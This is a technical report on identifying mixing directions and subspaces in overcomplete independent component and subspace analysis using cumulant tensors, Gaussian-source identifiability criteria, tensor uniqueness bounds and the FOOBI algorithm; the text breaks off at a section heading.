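# Identifying more subspaces than dimensions: cumulant tensors and block term decompositions

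## The mixing model and what identification means

Blind source separation is the problem of recovering hidden signals, and the proportions in which they were mixed, from measurements of the mixtures alone. In the usual example, several people talk in a room with several microphones. Each microphone picks up every voice at a different loudness, and the analyst has only the recordings. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) lists other uses, including brain signals, image decomposition and causal discovery. The classical methods assume at least as many measurements as signals. When the signals outnumber the measurements, the mixture is called overcomplete (or "underdetermined" by engineers), and only some of the properties that hold automatically in the classical case still hold.

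### The model

Collect the D measurements in a vector x and the J hidden sources in a vector s. The linear model is

x = As = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_J s_J,

where the mixing matrix A has D rows and J columns. The column a_j is the direction along which source j enters the measurements. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the sources are statistically independent random variables and tries to find A from x alone. The mixture is overcomplete when J exceeds D.

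A small case will serve throughout. Two measurements mix three sources:

x₁ = s₁ + s₃

x₂ = s₂ + s₃

The columns of A are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Let each source take the values +1 and −1 with equal probability.

Even with unlimited data, A can be identified at best up to the scale and order of its columns, because x doesn't change if we double a source and halve its column, or reorder the sources and their columns together. Two sources with collinear columns act as one, because the measurements contain only their weighted sum. We therefore assume from here on that no two columns are collinear.

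Measurement noise that is a linear mixture of independent components fits the same model if we count those components as extra sources, which increases J (Comon and Jutten, 2009, *Handbook of Blind Source Separation, Independent Component Analysis and Applications*, chapter on underdetermined mixtures).

Sources can also be vectors. With R groups, the model becomes

x = A₁s₁ + A₂s₂ + … + A_R s_R,

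where s_k has L_k components that may depend on one another but not on the other groups, and A_k has D rows and L_k columns. Recovering this structure is independent subspace analysis (ISA). Three two-dimensional sources in four measurements make an overcomplete mixture, since their dimensions add up to six. The ambiguity is larger here than for scalar sources. For any invertible matrix M, one can replace A_k by A_kM and s_k by M⁻¹s_k without changing x. The individual columns of A_k therefore have no meaning of their own, and the target is the subspace that they span.

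This version of the problem comes up in neural networks. A layer of a network turns each input into a list of D numbers, its activations, which we can treat as x. Many researchers suspect that a layer can represent more than D features (roughly, properties of the input) along overlapping directions, as long as few are present at once. Some features may need more than one dimension. For example, if a network arranged the seven days of the week on a circle, they would take up a plane. If features also add linearly and vary independently, their subspaces would be the column spaces of the matrices A_k in an overcomplete mixture. Whether real networks come close to meeting either condition is an empirical question, covered in a later section.

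### Why covariance leaves the mixing open

The obvious statistic to start from is the covariance matrix of x. If every source has mean zero and variance one, it equals AAᵀ. Now take any J by J orthogonal matrix Q, that is, a rotation with or without a reflection, and replace A by AQ. Since QQᵀ is the identity,

(AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ,

and the new mixing matrix fits the covariance exactly as well as the old one. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace this "factor rotation" problem to factor analysis, where statisticians met it decades ago. They also give the count behind it. A square n by n mixing matrix has n² unknown entries, but symmetry leaves only about n²/2 distinct covariances. Extra columns make the shortage worse.

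In the coin example, both measurements have variance 2 and their covariance is 1. A second matrix B, with columns (1, 2)/√3, (2, 1)/√3 and (1, −1)/√3, gives the same values. The variance of x₁ under B is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2, the variance of x₂ is the same, and the covariance is (2 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1. Yet no column of B has the same direction as a column of A. Covariance does not determine the number of sources either, because two sources with columns (√2, 1/√2) and (0, √(3/2)) also give these values.

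Analysts often whiten the data first by subtracting the mean and applying a linear map that turns the covariance into the identity. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) shows that, for square mixing, whitening reduces the unknown invertible matrix to an unknown orthogonal matrix. This uses all the information in the covariance, so the covariance cannot help identify the orthogonal matrix that remains.

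Factoring the raw data matrix instead of its covariance leaves the same ambiguity. If the matrix factors as ABᵀ, it also factors as (AM)(M⁻¹Bᵀ) for every invertible M (Sidiropoulos, De Lathauwer and colleagues, 2016, *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning*). Methods such as the singular value decomposition return a definite answer, which *Tensor Decompositions for Signal Processing Applications From Two-way to Multiway Component Analysis* (Cichocki, Mandic and colleagues, 2014) attributes to restrictive constraints such as orthogonality. Orthogonality can't hold in an overcomplete mixture, because a D-dimensional space has at most D mutually orthogonal directions.

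The mean and covariance determine a Gaussian distribution completely, so if the sources are Gaussian, no other statistic can distinguish A from AQ. Identifying A more precisely requires non-Gaussian sources.

### Cumulants

Cumulants are the statistics that extend covariance to higher orders. They come from the function

K(t) = log E[exp(tᵀx)],

where E denotes the expected value. The entries of the d-th cumulant κ_d(x) are the d-th partial derivatives of K at t = 0, one entry for each choice of d measurements. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the covariance. For variables with mean zero, the fourth has entries

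κ_ijkl = E[x_i x_j x_k x_l] − E[x_i x_j]E[x_k x_l] − E[x_i x_k]E[x_j x_l] − E[x_i x_l]E[x_j x_k].

For a single source, this reduces to κ₄(s) = E[s⁴] − 3(E[s²])². A fair ±1 coin has E[s²] = E[s⁴] = 1, so κ₄ = 1 − 3 = −2.

A sparse source that is nonzero with probability p, and then takes the values ±1/√p with equal probability, has variance one. Its fourth moment is 1/p, so its fourth cumulant is κ₄ = 1/p − 3. If the source is active in one sample out of a hundred, κ₄ = 97. At p = 1/3, κ₄ is exactly zero even though the source is not Gaussian, so a method that relies only on fourth cumulants will miss it.

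The rest of this report depends on three properties of cumulants. The first is that they add over independent variables. If u and v are independent, the expectation of exp(tᵀ(u + v)) is a product of two factors, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Ordinary moments generally do not add. For example, the sum of two independent fair coins with values ±1 is 0 half the time and otherwise ±2, so its fourth moment is 8, whereas the separate fourth moments add up to 2. The fourth cumulant of the sum is 8 − 3·2² = −4, and each coin has fourth cumulant −2.

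Cumulants are also multilinear. If x = As, then each entry of κ_d(x) is a sum of entries of κ_d(s), each multiplied by d entries of A. In particular, scaling a source by c multiplies its d-th cumulant by c^d.

Finally, every cumulant of a Gaussian above order two is zero, because K is then a quadratic function of t and its higher derivatives vanish. Independent Gaussian noise of any strength therefore contributes nothing to the exact fourth cumulant of x, though it still affects estimates from a finite sample. Conversely, a variable is Gaussian if the logarithm of its characteristic function, the counterpart of K with an imaginary argument, is a polynomial. Comon and Jutten quote this as a theorem of Marcinkiewicz from 1938. A non-Gaussian source can have a zero fourth cumulant, as the p = 1/3 source does, but if all its cumulants exist, at least one of higher order must be nonzero.

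Independence makes every mixed cumulant of the sources zero, so κ_d(s) has nonzero entries only where all d indices agree. Multilinearity then gives the equation at the centre of the subject:

κ_d(x) = κ_d(s₁) a₁^⊗d + κ_d(s₂) a₂^⊗d + … + κ_d(s_J) a_J^⊗d.

Here a^⊗d is the array whose (i₁, …, i_d) entry is the product of entries i₁, …, i_d of a. Each source contributes one term, and finding A means splitting the sum into these terms. A vector source contributes a term confined to the column space of A_k, which a separate section covers.

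### Tensors, flattenings and genericity

A tensor of order d is an array of numbers with d indices, and each index position is called a mode. A vector has order one and a matrix has order two. The fourth cumulant of two measurements is a 2 by 2 by 2 by 2 tensor with 16 entries. It is symmetric, meaning that reordering an entry's indices doesn't change its value, so only five entries are distinct: κ₁₁₁₁, κ₁₁₁₂, κ₁₁₂₂, κ₁₂₂₂ and κ₂₂₂₂.

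A rank-one term is an outer product of vectors. For a = (1, 2), the matrix a^⊗2 has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the five distinct entries of a^⊗4 are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of rank-one terms that add up to it.

Flattening rearranges a tensor into a matrix, so ordinary linear algebra applies. A fourth-order tensor T flattens into a matrix that acts on symmetric D by D matrices. This matrix sends M to the matrix whose (i, j) entry is the sum of T_ijkl M_kl over all k and l. A rank-one term a^⊗4 sends M to (aᵀMa) times aaᵀ. For example, if a = (1, 2) and M is the identity, the result is 5 times the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4).

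The flattened fourth cumulant can have rank above D because its columns are symmetric D by D matrices written as vectors. Such matrices form a space of dimension D(D + 1)/2, which is 3 when D is 2. In the coin example, the matrices a₁a₁ᵀ, a₂a₂ᵀ and a₃a₃ᵀ are linearly independent, though the vectors a₁, a₂ and a₃ cannot be. The flattened fourth cumulant therefore has rank 3, which under the model proves that the two measurements contain at least three non-Gaussian sources. Their covariance matrix could not show this, because its rank is at most 2.

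Many results in this field hold only for "generic" mixing matrices. De Lathauwer, Castaing and Cardoso (2007), in *Fourth-Order Cumulant-Based Blind Identification of Underdetermined Mixtures*, call a property generic if it holds with probability one when the entries of A are drawn from continuous probability densities. Such results usually rely on the fact, stated by Sidiropoulos and colleagues, that a polynomial that is nonzero at one point is nonzero everywhere except on a set of measure zero. For example, two columns (a, b) and (c, d) in the plane are collinear only if ad − bc = 0, which has probability zero when the entries are drawn this way. A generic result can still fail for a particular matrix. De Lathauwer and colleagues warn that the geometry of an antenna array can impose a structure on the cumulant that lowers the number of sources one can handle below the generic figure.

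### Four questions about one mixture

Hyvärinen and colleagues define a model as identifiable when two different parameter values never produce the same distribution of observations, and they stress that this is a property of the model and not of any estimation method. For mixtures one relaxes the definition to allow for scale and order. People also use the word more loosely, and a claim to have "identified" an overcomplete mixture might answer any of these questions:

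- Does the distribution of x determine A?
- Does the cumulant of one particular order determine A?
- Can anyone compute A from that information in reasonable time?
- Given A, can one recover the source values behind each observation?

The literature has long distinguished some of these notions. Eriksson and Koivunen (2004), in *Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models*, prove a separate theorem for each of the three notions in their title.

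The full distribution determines A whenever no source is Gaussian and no two columns are collinear, even with more sources than measurements. One Gaussian source can be enough to spoil this, and Wang and Seigal show how with the same matrix A as in the coin example. Let e₁ and e₂ be independent exponential variables and g₁ and g₂ independent standard Gaussians. Take the sources e₁, e₂ − g₁ + g₂ and g₁ + g₂. They are independent, because the sum and the difference of two such Gaussians are independent, and they produce the measurements

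x₁ = e₁ + g₁ + g₂

x₂ = e₂ + 2g₂.

The sources e₁ + g₁, e₂ and g₂ produce the same measurements with the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2). Both explanations have three independent sources, the last of which is Gaussian, but its direction differs between them. No amount of data could distinguish the two explanations.

With coins as sources, the distribution does decide. Under A the measurement x₁ takes the values −2, 0 and 2; under the rival matrix B it takes the values 0, ±2/√3 and ±4/√3. A handful of noiseless observations would settle it. The fourth cumulant, however, would not:

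| Statistic of x | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of x₁, and of x₂ | 2 | 2 |
| Covariance of x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| κ₁₁₁₁ and κ₂₂₂₂ | −4 | −4 |
| κ₁₁₁₂, κ₁₁₂₂ and κ₁₂₂₂ | −2 | −2 |
| Sixth cumulant of x₁ | 32 | about 39.1 |

The third and fifth cumulants are zero in both cases because the coins are symmetric. So the first cumulant that differs between A and B is the sixth.

Whitening explains the coincidence. In whitened coordinates, the three columns of A lie along lines 60 degrees apart, and B is the same arrangement turned by 30 degrees. In *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026) study this geometry for any number of sources J. The directions are equally spaced in the plane, the sources are symmetric and share a known distribution, and the only unknown is a common rotation. Because of the equal spacing, no cumulant of order below 2J depends on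 the rotation. With ten sources, the first cumulant that does has order 20. For the non-Gaussian source distribution they analyse, the full distribution of x still determines the rotation, up to a turn by one column spacing, which only renumbers the columns. But the number of observations needed to estimate the rotation grows exponentially with J, so a realistic sample may be too small even when the distribution of x determines the rotation.

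Two measurements are too few for the fourth cumulant, even without equal spacing. If the source distributions are unknown, three sources give six unknowns (three directions and three weights), but the cumulant has only five distinct entries. Comon and Jutten report that with two sensors, an overcomplete mixture never meets the necessary condition for a unique decomposition. The situation improves quickly as D grows, which is why fourth-order methods are useful.

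Computing the mixture is a separate problem from proving that it is identifiable. The earliest identifiability results for linear mixtures date from the 1950s, but Comon and Jutten remark that nobody could build a numerical algorithm from the proofs. There is also no general-purpose method for decomposing a cumulant tensor, since finding the rank of a tensor is NP-hard in general, as Cichocki and colleagues note. The practical algorithms work because they use extra structure, and each can handle only a limited number of sources, which can be lower than the number at which uniqueness fails.

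### Recovering the mixing and recovering the sources

When J is at most D and A has full rank, multiplying x by a left inverse of A recovers the sources, exactly if there is no noise. An overcomplete A has no left inverse. In the coin example, A maps the vector (1, 1, −1) to zero, since 1 − 1 = 0 in both measurements. If s explains an observation, then s + c(1, 1, −1) explains it equally well for every number c. In general, if A has rank D, the candidate source vectors for each observation form an affine set (a shifted linear subspace) of dimension J − D. More samples do not help recover the sources, because each new observation adds J unknown source values and only D equations. They can still help identify A, because all observations share it.

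Choosing among the candidates requires more information about the sources. *Blind Channel Identification and Extraction of more Sources than Sensors* treats three sources and two sensors. Its algorithm for finding the mixture does not need the source distributions, but its algorithm for extracting the sources assumes a known discrete distribution. In the coin example, knowing the distribution usually determines the sources. The eight combinations of three coins produce seven distinct observations, and six of these have a single explanation. The exception, x = (0, 0), arises from both (1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) and occurs in a quarter of all samples.

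Sparsity is the more common assumption. If at most one source is active at a time, the observation (3, 3) can only come from s₃ = 3, because it lies along the third column and no other. If two sources are active, the observation no longer determines them, even in the two-dimensional example. The observation (5, 2) could come from (5, 2, 0), (3, 0, 2) or (0, −3, 5). De Lathauwer and colleagues describe the standard remedy for sources with Laplacian distributions, which have a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. It uses linear programming to pick the most probable candidate. When the sources have equal scales, this means minimising the sum of absolute values. The sums for the three candidates are 7, 5 and 8, so the method returns (3, 0, 2). If the true sources were (5, 2, 0), this answer is wrong even though the mixing matrix is correct.

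The distribution of each source may be identifiable even when its value in each sample is not. De Lathauwer and colleagues say that the source densities are unique under mildly restrictive conditions, but those conditions can fail. Comon and Jutten give an example with two measurements and four sources, where the columns of the mixing matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The measurements also contain independent Gaussian components of equal variance. One can assign these components to the first two sources, or combine them and assign the combinations to the last two. Both assignments produce identical measurements with the same mixing matrix but different source distributions.

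## Counting how many single directions cumulants can determine

The number of mixing directions that D measurements can determine depends on which statistics of x the analyst uses and on whether any source is Gaussian. For ten measurements and a generic mixing matrix, the fourth cumulant alone determines up to 71 directions. If one source is Gaussian and the analyst wants its direction too, the limit is about 45. If no source is Gaussian, the exact distribution of x determines any number of directions. These figures assume perfect knowledge of the statistics. Practical algorithms recover fewer directions, and finite samples reduce the number further.

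### Why fourth powers can be unique

Since tᵀx is the sum of the terms (a_jᵀt)s_j, and the sources are independent, the function K splits into one part per source:

K_x(t) = K₁(a₁ᵀt) + K₂(a₂ᵀt) + … + K_J(a_Jᵀt).

Expanding each part in powers of t and keeping the terms of degree four gives

f(t) = (1/24) [κ₄(s₁)(a₁ᵀt)⁴ + … + κ₄(s_J)(a_Jᵀt)⁴].

The coefficients of this polynomial are the entries of κ₄(x), up to fixed factors. Finding the columns from the fourth cumulant therefore means writing a known polynomial as a weighted sum of fourth powers. Finding them from the covariance is the same problem with squares instead of fourth powers.

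Squares do not have a unique answer. For example, t₁² + t₂² is also ½(t₁ + t₂)² + ½(t₁ − t₂)², and any other rotation works as well. With fourth powers the same rotation gives

½(t₁ + t₂)⁴ + ½(t₁ − t₂)⁴ = t₁⁴ + 6t₁²t₂² + t₂⁴,

which is a different polynomial from t₁⁴ + t₂⁴.

We can rule out every alternative at once with the flattened cumulant, which sends a symmetric matrix M to the sum of κ₄(s_j)(a_jᵀMa_j) a_ja_jᵀ over all j. We call a_ja_jᵀ the square of a_j. If the J squares are linearly independent and no κ₄(s_j) is zero, the outputs fill the span of the squares. If J other vectors b₁, …, b_J produce the same cumulant, their squares must span the same space, so every b_kb_kᵀ is a rank-one matrix in the span of the a_ja_jᵀ. For t₁⁴ + t₂⁴, that span consists of the diagonal 2 by 2 matrices, and a diagonal matrix of rank one has a single nonzero entry, so the two original directions are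 the only candidates.

This argument excludes nothing for the covariance, because the outputs of the covariance matrix make up the whole span of the a_j, and every vector in that span could be a column.

### Non-Gaussian sources and the full distribution

Eriksson (2004), in *Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation*, restates a theorem that Eriksson and Koivunen published the same year. The theorem is the basis for the earlier result that the distribution of x determines A if no source is Gaussian and no two columns are collinear. The distribution also determines J. The theorem sets no upper limit on J and does not require any moments to exist, so it covers heavy-tailed sources that have no cumulants.

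The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a second explanation of the same x has a column b that is not collinear with any a_j, and let ψ be the logarithm of the characteristic function of the source along b. Both explanations give the same K, here with an imaginary argument so that it exists near zero for every distribution. Setting the two sums equal expresses ψ(bᵀt) as a sum of functions, each depending on t only through cᵀt for some other column c. For each c, choose a step h that is perpendicular to c but not to b. Replacing t by t + h leaves the function of cᵀt unchanged, so subtracting the two versions of the equation removes it. After one such subtraction for every c, the right side is zero and the left side is a repeated difference of ψ, so ψ must be a polynomial. By the theorem of Marcinkiewicz, the source along b is then Gaussian, contrary to the assumption that it is non-Gaussian.

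Without the ban on collinear columns, J would have no definite value. For example, a Poisson source with mean 1 has the same distribution as the sum of ten independent Poisson sources, each with mean 0.1, so the model could replace one source with ten that share its direction. Eriksson makes this point for every infinitely divisible distribution, a class that includes the Poisson and gamma families.

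Eriksson also shows that the source distributions are unique if the sources are non-Gaussian, their characteristic functions are never zero, and the squares a_ja_jᵀ are linearly independent. With ten measurements, the symmetric matrices form a 55-dimensional space, so a generic A has independent squares as long as J is at most 55. Comon and Jutten's example of ambiguous source distributions has four columns in the plane, whose squares lie in a three-dimensional space and so cannot be independent.

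### Counting equations for the fourth cumulant

An analyst who uses only the fourth cumulant has a finite number of equations. A symmetric fourth-order tensor has D(D + 1)(D + 2)(D + 3)/24 distinct entries, which is 715 for D = 10. Each source brings D unknowns, namely D − 1 for its direction and one for its weight. The two counts balance at

J = (D + 1)(D + 2)(D + 3)/24,

or 71.5 when D = 10. With 72 sources there are 720 unknowns and 715 equations, so a generic set of directions belongs to a family of solutions with at least five free parameters. Counting proves that much.

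Having fewer unknowns than equations does not guarantee a unique answer. For a covariance matrix with D = 10 and J = 5, there are 50 unknowns and 55 distinct entries, but rotating the five columns among themselves gives a ten-parameter family of solutions.

For cumulants of order three and above, the converse holds with very few exceptions. *On Generic Identifiability of Symmetric Tensors of Subgeneric Rank* (Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven, 2015) completes the proof that a generic sum of J powers has only one decomposition whenever J is strictly below the balance point. It adds the case of order three, since Ballico had already settled orders four and higher. For ten measurements, the fourth cumulant therefore determines up to 71 generic directions, provided every source has a nonzero fourth cumulant.

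The one exception at order four is D = 4 with J = 8, where there are exactly two decompositions even though J is below the balance point of 8.75. A quadratic equation bᵀQb = 0 in four variables has ten coefficients, and requiring it to hold at eight given directions leaves a two-dimensional family of equations. The common solutions of these equations form a curve through all eight directions, and the second decomposition uses eight other points on this curve. Some of those points may be complex, since the theorem counts complex decompositions.

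Counting can also fail when there are as many equations as unknowns. With D = 3 and J = 5 there are 15 of each, but a generic sum of five fourth powers has infinitely many decompositions, not the finite number that counting suggests. This is because Alexander and Hirschowitz proved that a generic fourth-order tensor with D = 3 has rank six, so sums of five fourth powers fill only a lower-dimensional part of the space.

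### One Gaussian source

The fourth cumulant of a Gaussian source is zero, so its column does not appear in f(t). Essentially the same subtraction argument as before shows that the columns of the non-Gaussian sources remain unique however many Gaussian sources the mixture contains, so independent Gaussian noise cannot make them ambiguous. But the Gaussian source's column appears only in the covariance, together with the variances of all the other sources.

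Two Gaussian sources always leave their own columns ambiguous, because one can rotate them into each other. For a single Gaussian source, Eriksson concluded in 2004 that even one is too many when the mixture is overcomplete. That is true of some matrices and false of others. Wang and Seigal found the exact dividing line. They call A identifiable if x determines it for every choice of sources with at most one Gaussian among them, compared with rival explanations that have no more sources and the same number of Gaussian ones. If no two columns are collinear, A is identifiable exactly when

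the span of a₁a₁ᵀ, …, a_Ja_Jᵀ contains no real matrix bbᵀ other than multiples of the a_ja_jᵀ.

To see why this suffices, let the last source be Gaussian and compare two explanations. They share the other J − 1 columns, so they can differ only in the Gaussian column, which is a_J in one and b in the other. Comparing the terms of degree two in K gives

bbᵀ = a_Ja_Jᵀ + λ₁a₁a₁ᵀ + … + λ_{J−1}a_{J−1}a_{J−1}ᵀ

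for some numbers λ_j. If the span contains no new squares, b must be collinear with a_J.

Conversely, any equation of this form yields a counterexample. Suppose both explanations start with the same non-Gaussian sources. For each nonzero λ_j, we add an independent Gaussian of variance |λ_j| to source j, in the first explanation if λ_j is positive and in the second if it is negative. The Gaussian parts of x then have equal covariances, so x has the same distribution under both explanations.

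The 2 by 3 example of the previous section, with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), comes from this recipe. For b = (1, 2),

bbᵀ = −a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ + 2a₃a₃ᵀ.

The Gaussian column was (1, 1) in one explanation and (1, 2) in the other. In fact these are the two ends of a continuum. For every m between 1 and 2, one can produce the same measurements from

- e₁ plus a Gaussian of variance 2 − 2/m, along (1, 0),
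- e₂ plus a Gaussian of variance 4 − 2m, along (0, 1),
- a Gaussian of variance 2/m, along (1, m).

The Gaussian parts always contribute variances 2 and 4 and covariance 2, so the data say nothing about m within this range.

This trade requires at least one non-Gaussian source to have a Gaussian part that can be moved to another source. If none does, the λ_j cannot be positive, so bbᵀ must equal a_Ja_Jᵀ minus nonnegative multiples of other squares. Such a matrix has a negative eigenvalue unless all the multiples are zero. Since bbᵀ has no negative eigenvalue, the multiples must be zero and bbᵀ = a_Ja_Jᵀ. The criterion therefore describes the worst case over source distributions, and a particular mixture that fails it may still have only one explanation of this type.

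### A matrix that passes

Wang and Seigal's positive example has four measurements and six sources. Its columns are the four coordinate vectors together with (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1). They check the criterion by computer algebra, but it is easy to do by hand. The squares of the coordinate vectors span all diagonal matrices, so only the off-diagonal entries of bbᵀ impose conditions. These are

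b₁b₄ = 0, b₁b₂ = b₁b₃, b₂b₄ = b₃b₄, b₂b₃ = b₁b₂ + b₂b₄.

Suppose b₄ = 0. If b₁ is nonzero, then b₂ = b₃ and b₂² = b₁b₂, so b is a multiple of (1, 0, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 1, 0). If b₁ is also zero, then b₂b₃ = 0, so b is a multiple of (0, 1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 0). If b₄ is nonzero, then b₁ = 0, and the same steps show that b is a multiple of (0, 0, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 1, 1). Every solution is therefore a multiple of one of the six columns, so the matrix is identifiable.

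So the fourth cumulant determines the five non-Gaussian columns if their fourth cumulants are nonzero, and the covariance then determines the sixth. Wang and Seigal use a classical criterion of Kruskal for the first step. At order four, it guarantees uniqueness for up to 2k − 2 terms if every k of the columns are linearly independent. Here any three columns are independent but some sets of four are not, so the criterion covers only four terms. The span argument proves uniqueness for all five.

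### Where the limit comes from

For generic matrices, Wang and Seigal reduce the criterion to a count, with three cases:

- If J is at most D(D − 1)/2, A is identifiable. So are generic 2 by 2 and 3 by 4 matrices.
- If J = D(D − 1)/2 + 1, D is at least 4, and D leaves a remainder of 2 or 3 on division by 4, a random A is identifiable with a probability strictly between zero and one.
- For every other combination of D and J, A is not identifiable.

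With ten measurements, 45 sources are always safe in the generic sense, 46 sometimes work, and 47 never do.

The symmetric matrices have dimension D(D + 1)/2, so the proof describes the span of J generic squares as the solution set of D(D + 1)/2 − J linear equations. For a matrix of the form bbᵀ, each equation is quadratic in b. Ignoring scale, b has D − 1 unknowns, or nine when D = 10.

With 45 sources there are ten equations in nine unknowns. The 45 columns are solutions by construction, and generically they are the only ones, by the generalised trisecant lemma from algebraic geometry. The simplest case of the lemma is that a line through two general points of a curve in three-dimensional space does not meet the curve a third time, provided the curve does not lie in a plane. With 47 sources there are only eight equations, so there are infinitely many solutions, and Wang and Seigal prove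 that some of the additional solutions are real.

At 46 sources, the numbers of equations and unknowns agree, and the system has 2⁹ = 512 complex solutions. Of these, 46 are the columns, and the other 466 do not matter if none of them is real. Non-real solutions come in conjugate pairs, so the number of real solutions is always even. Since 46 is even, the columns can be the only real solutions. With eight measurements, the corresponding J is 29, which is odd, so there must be at least one real solution besides the columns.

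*A Real Generalized Trisecant Trichotomy* (Ranestad, Seigal and Wang, 2024) extends this reasoning beyond squares of vectors. As the span moves continuously, real solutions appear or disappear two at a time, so every number of the right parity between the minimum and the maximum occurs. For D = 10, the number of real solutions can be any even number from 0 to 512. The theorem does not give the probability of each number, and Wang and Seigal list the probability of identifiability in the borderline case as an open problem.

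The table compares the two limits for generic matrices. The middle column gives the largest J below the balance point for which the decomposition is unique. In the last column, J includes the Gaussian source.

| D | Fourth cumulant alone, no Gaussian source | All columns, one Gaussian source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 | 20 | 15, sometimes 16 |
| 10 | 71 | 45, sometimes 46 |

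The limit of 45 applies only if the analyst needs the Gaussian column. In a mixture of 59 non-Gaussian sources and one Gaussian source, the fourth cumulant still generically determines the 59 non-Gaussian columns.

With 60 non-Gaussian sources and ten measurements, only one set of 60 directions reproduces the cumulant, but an algorithm that searches the same span for rank-one matrices cannot pick out the columns. The squares of the columns span the whole 55-dimensional space of symmetric matrices, so every vector b is a candidate.

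### Testing the criterion on data

Wang and Seigal recover the mixing matrix A when one source is Gaussian. They first decompose the fourth cumulant to get the columns of the non-Gaussian sources. They then look for one more rank-one matrix in the span of the covariance and the outer products of those columns with themselves. They prove that for generic A, the second and fourth cumulants suffice up to J = D(D − 1)/2 if the non-Gaussian sources have nonzero fourth cumulants.

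In simulations with exact cumulants and 1,000 trials for each matrix size, the average error was low up to the predicted limit and grew beyond it. For six and seven measurements, where the directions may or may not be recoverable in the borderline case, the error rose only slightly in that case. A Gaussian source with a larger variance was easier to locate.

They also applied the method to image patches of 7 by 7 pixels (D = 49), fitting 114 sources separately to two halves of the data with 400,000 patches each. The two estimates of the Gaussian column had a cosine similarity of 0.99. This is good evidence that the estimate is stable, but weaker evidence that the patches are mixtures of independent sources, since a wrong model could also give similar estimates on both halves.

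### When a particular matrix is not generic

A mixing matrix from an application may have structure that a random one lacks. The simplest structure that causes problems is three columns in a common plane. Wang and Seigal show that such matrices fail their criterion however many measurements there are, because the three columns contain a copy of the 2 by 3 counterexample. The fourth cumulant also fails to determine three coplanar columns, even without a Gaussian source. It gives one equation too few, as with two measurements, so a one-parameter family of triples generically gives the same sum. More measurements don't help if the columns stay coplanar. If the sources are non-Gaussian, the full distribution still determines the columns.

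A matrix with special structure can also be identifiable when a generic matrix of the same size is not. Wang and Seigal construct one with four measurements and eight sources. Such exceptions exist for every J up to 2^(D−1), which is 512 for ten measurements. It is not known whether any exist for larger J.

Testing the actual matrix would be better than relying on genericity, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for checking Wang and Seigal's criterion. Solving the quadratic equations symbolically can take time doubly exponential in D.

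For the fourth cumulant alone, Chiantini and colleagues give a sufficient test that uses mostly linear algebra. Given a proposed list of J directions, it first checks that small changes to them alter the tensor in JD independent ways. It then uses the flattened tensor to check that the set of all sums of J fourth powers is smooth at this tensor. Finally, it checks second derivatives at each direction to exclude the kind of curve that makes uniqueness fail for D = 4 and J = 8. If every check succeeds, the decomposition is unique. With ten measurements, the test can succeed for up to 25 directions, compared with 18 for Kruskal's criterion. Without some other proof, a claim to have found the unique set of 60 directions would therefore rest on the assumption that the matrix is generic.

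### What higher orders add

Higher cumulants have more entries, so their limits are higher. The theorem of Chiantini and colleagues gives the following figures for ten measurements:

| Order of the cumulant | Distinct entries | Directions determined generically |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 220 | 21 |
| 4 | 715 | 71 |
| 5 | 2,002 | 200 |
| 6 | 5,005 | 500 |

The theorem has two exceptions at other orders, order three with D = 6 and order six with D = 3. Both involve nine directions, and each again has exactly two decompositions.

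The span argument extends to higher even orders. At order six, one flattens the cumulant into a matrix that acts on symmetric third-order tensors and looks for third powers b^⊗3 in its output. By the bound of Ranestad and colleagues, this proves uniqueness for up to 210 generic directions when D = 10, compared with 45 at order four.

Cumulants of a given order can identify only the sources whose cumulant of that order is nonzero. Third and fifth cumulants are zero for symmetric sources. The sparse source with p = 1/3 has a fourth cumulant of zero, but its sixth cumulant is 9 − 15·3 + 30 = −6, so order six can identify it. Higher cumulants are harder to estimate, which a later section covers.

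In the plane, more sources require cumulants of higher order. A cumulant of order d has d + 1 distinct entries there, and J directions with their weights have 2J unknowns. If the sources are symmetric, only even orders carry information, and the lowest one with enough entries is 2J. Combining all the lower even orders always leaves exactly one equation too few, because the orders 2, 4, …, 2J − 2 have J² − 1 entries in total, while the J directions and their separate weights at each order make J² unknowns. In the equally spaced arrangement that Xiao and colleagues study, the missing equation corresponds to the common rotation of the directions.

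## Computing single directions from the fourth-order cumulant

With ten measurements, the fourth cumulant determines up to 71 generic directions, but the uniqueness proof gives no practical way to find them. In 2007, De Lathauwer and colleagues proposed FOOBI ("fourth-order-only blind identification"), a method that finds many of them using only eigenvectors and linear equations. With ten measurements, FOOBI can handle at most 41 sources, and the proof that covers every D guarantees success only up to 15.

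### From the cumulant to an unknown rotation

Suppose first that every source has a positive fourth cumulant, as sparse sources do if they are active less than a third of the time. Flatten the fourth cumulant of x into a matrix C that acts on symmetric D by D matrices. Multiply each square a_ja_jᵀ by the square root of κ₄(s_j), write it as a vector, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix S. The formula for the cumulant then becomes

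C = SSᵀ.

The analyst knows C but not S. If the squares are linearly independent, C has exactly J nonzero eigenvalues, so counting them gives the number of sources. Scale each of the J eigenvectors by the square root of its eigenvalue and collect the results in a matrix H. Then C = HHᵀ as well, so

S = HQ

for some J by J orthogonal matrix Q.

Covariance leaves the same ambiguity between A and AQ, but here the columns of S have rank one when reshaped into D by D matrices. Most rotations destroy this property, so to find Q, we look for combinations of the eigenvectors that also have rank one when reshaped.

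If every fourth cumulant is negative, as with the coins, the same steps work for −C. If the signs are mixed, Q is no longer orthogonal. De Lathauwer and colleagues then allow Q to be any invertible matrix, which changes only the final diagonalisation.

### Replacing quadratic equations with linear ones

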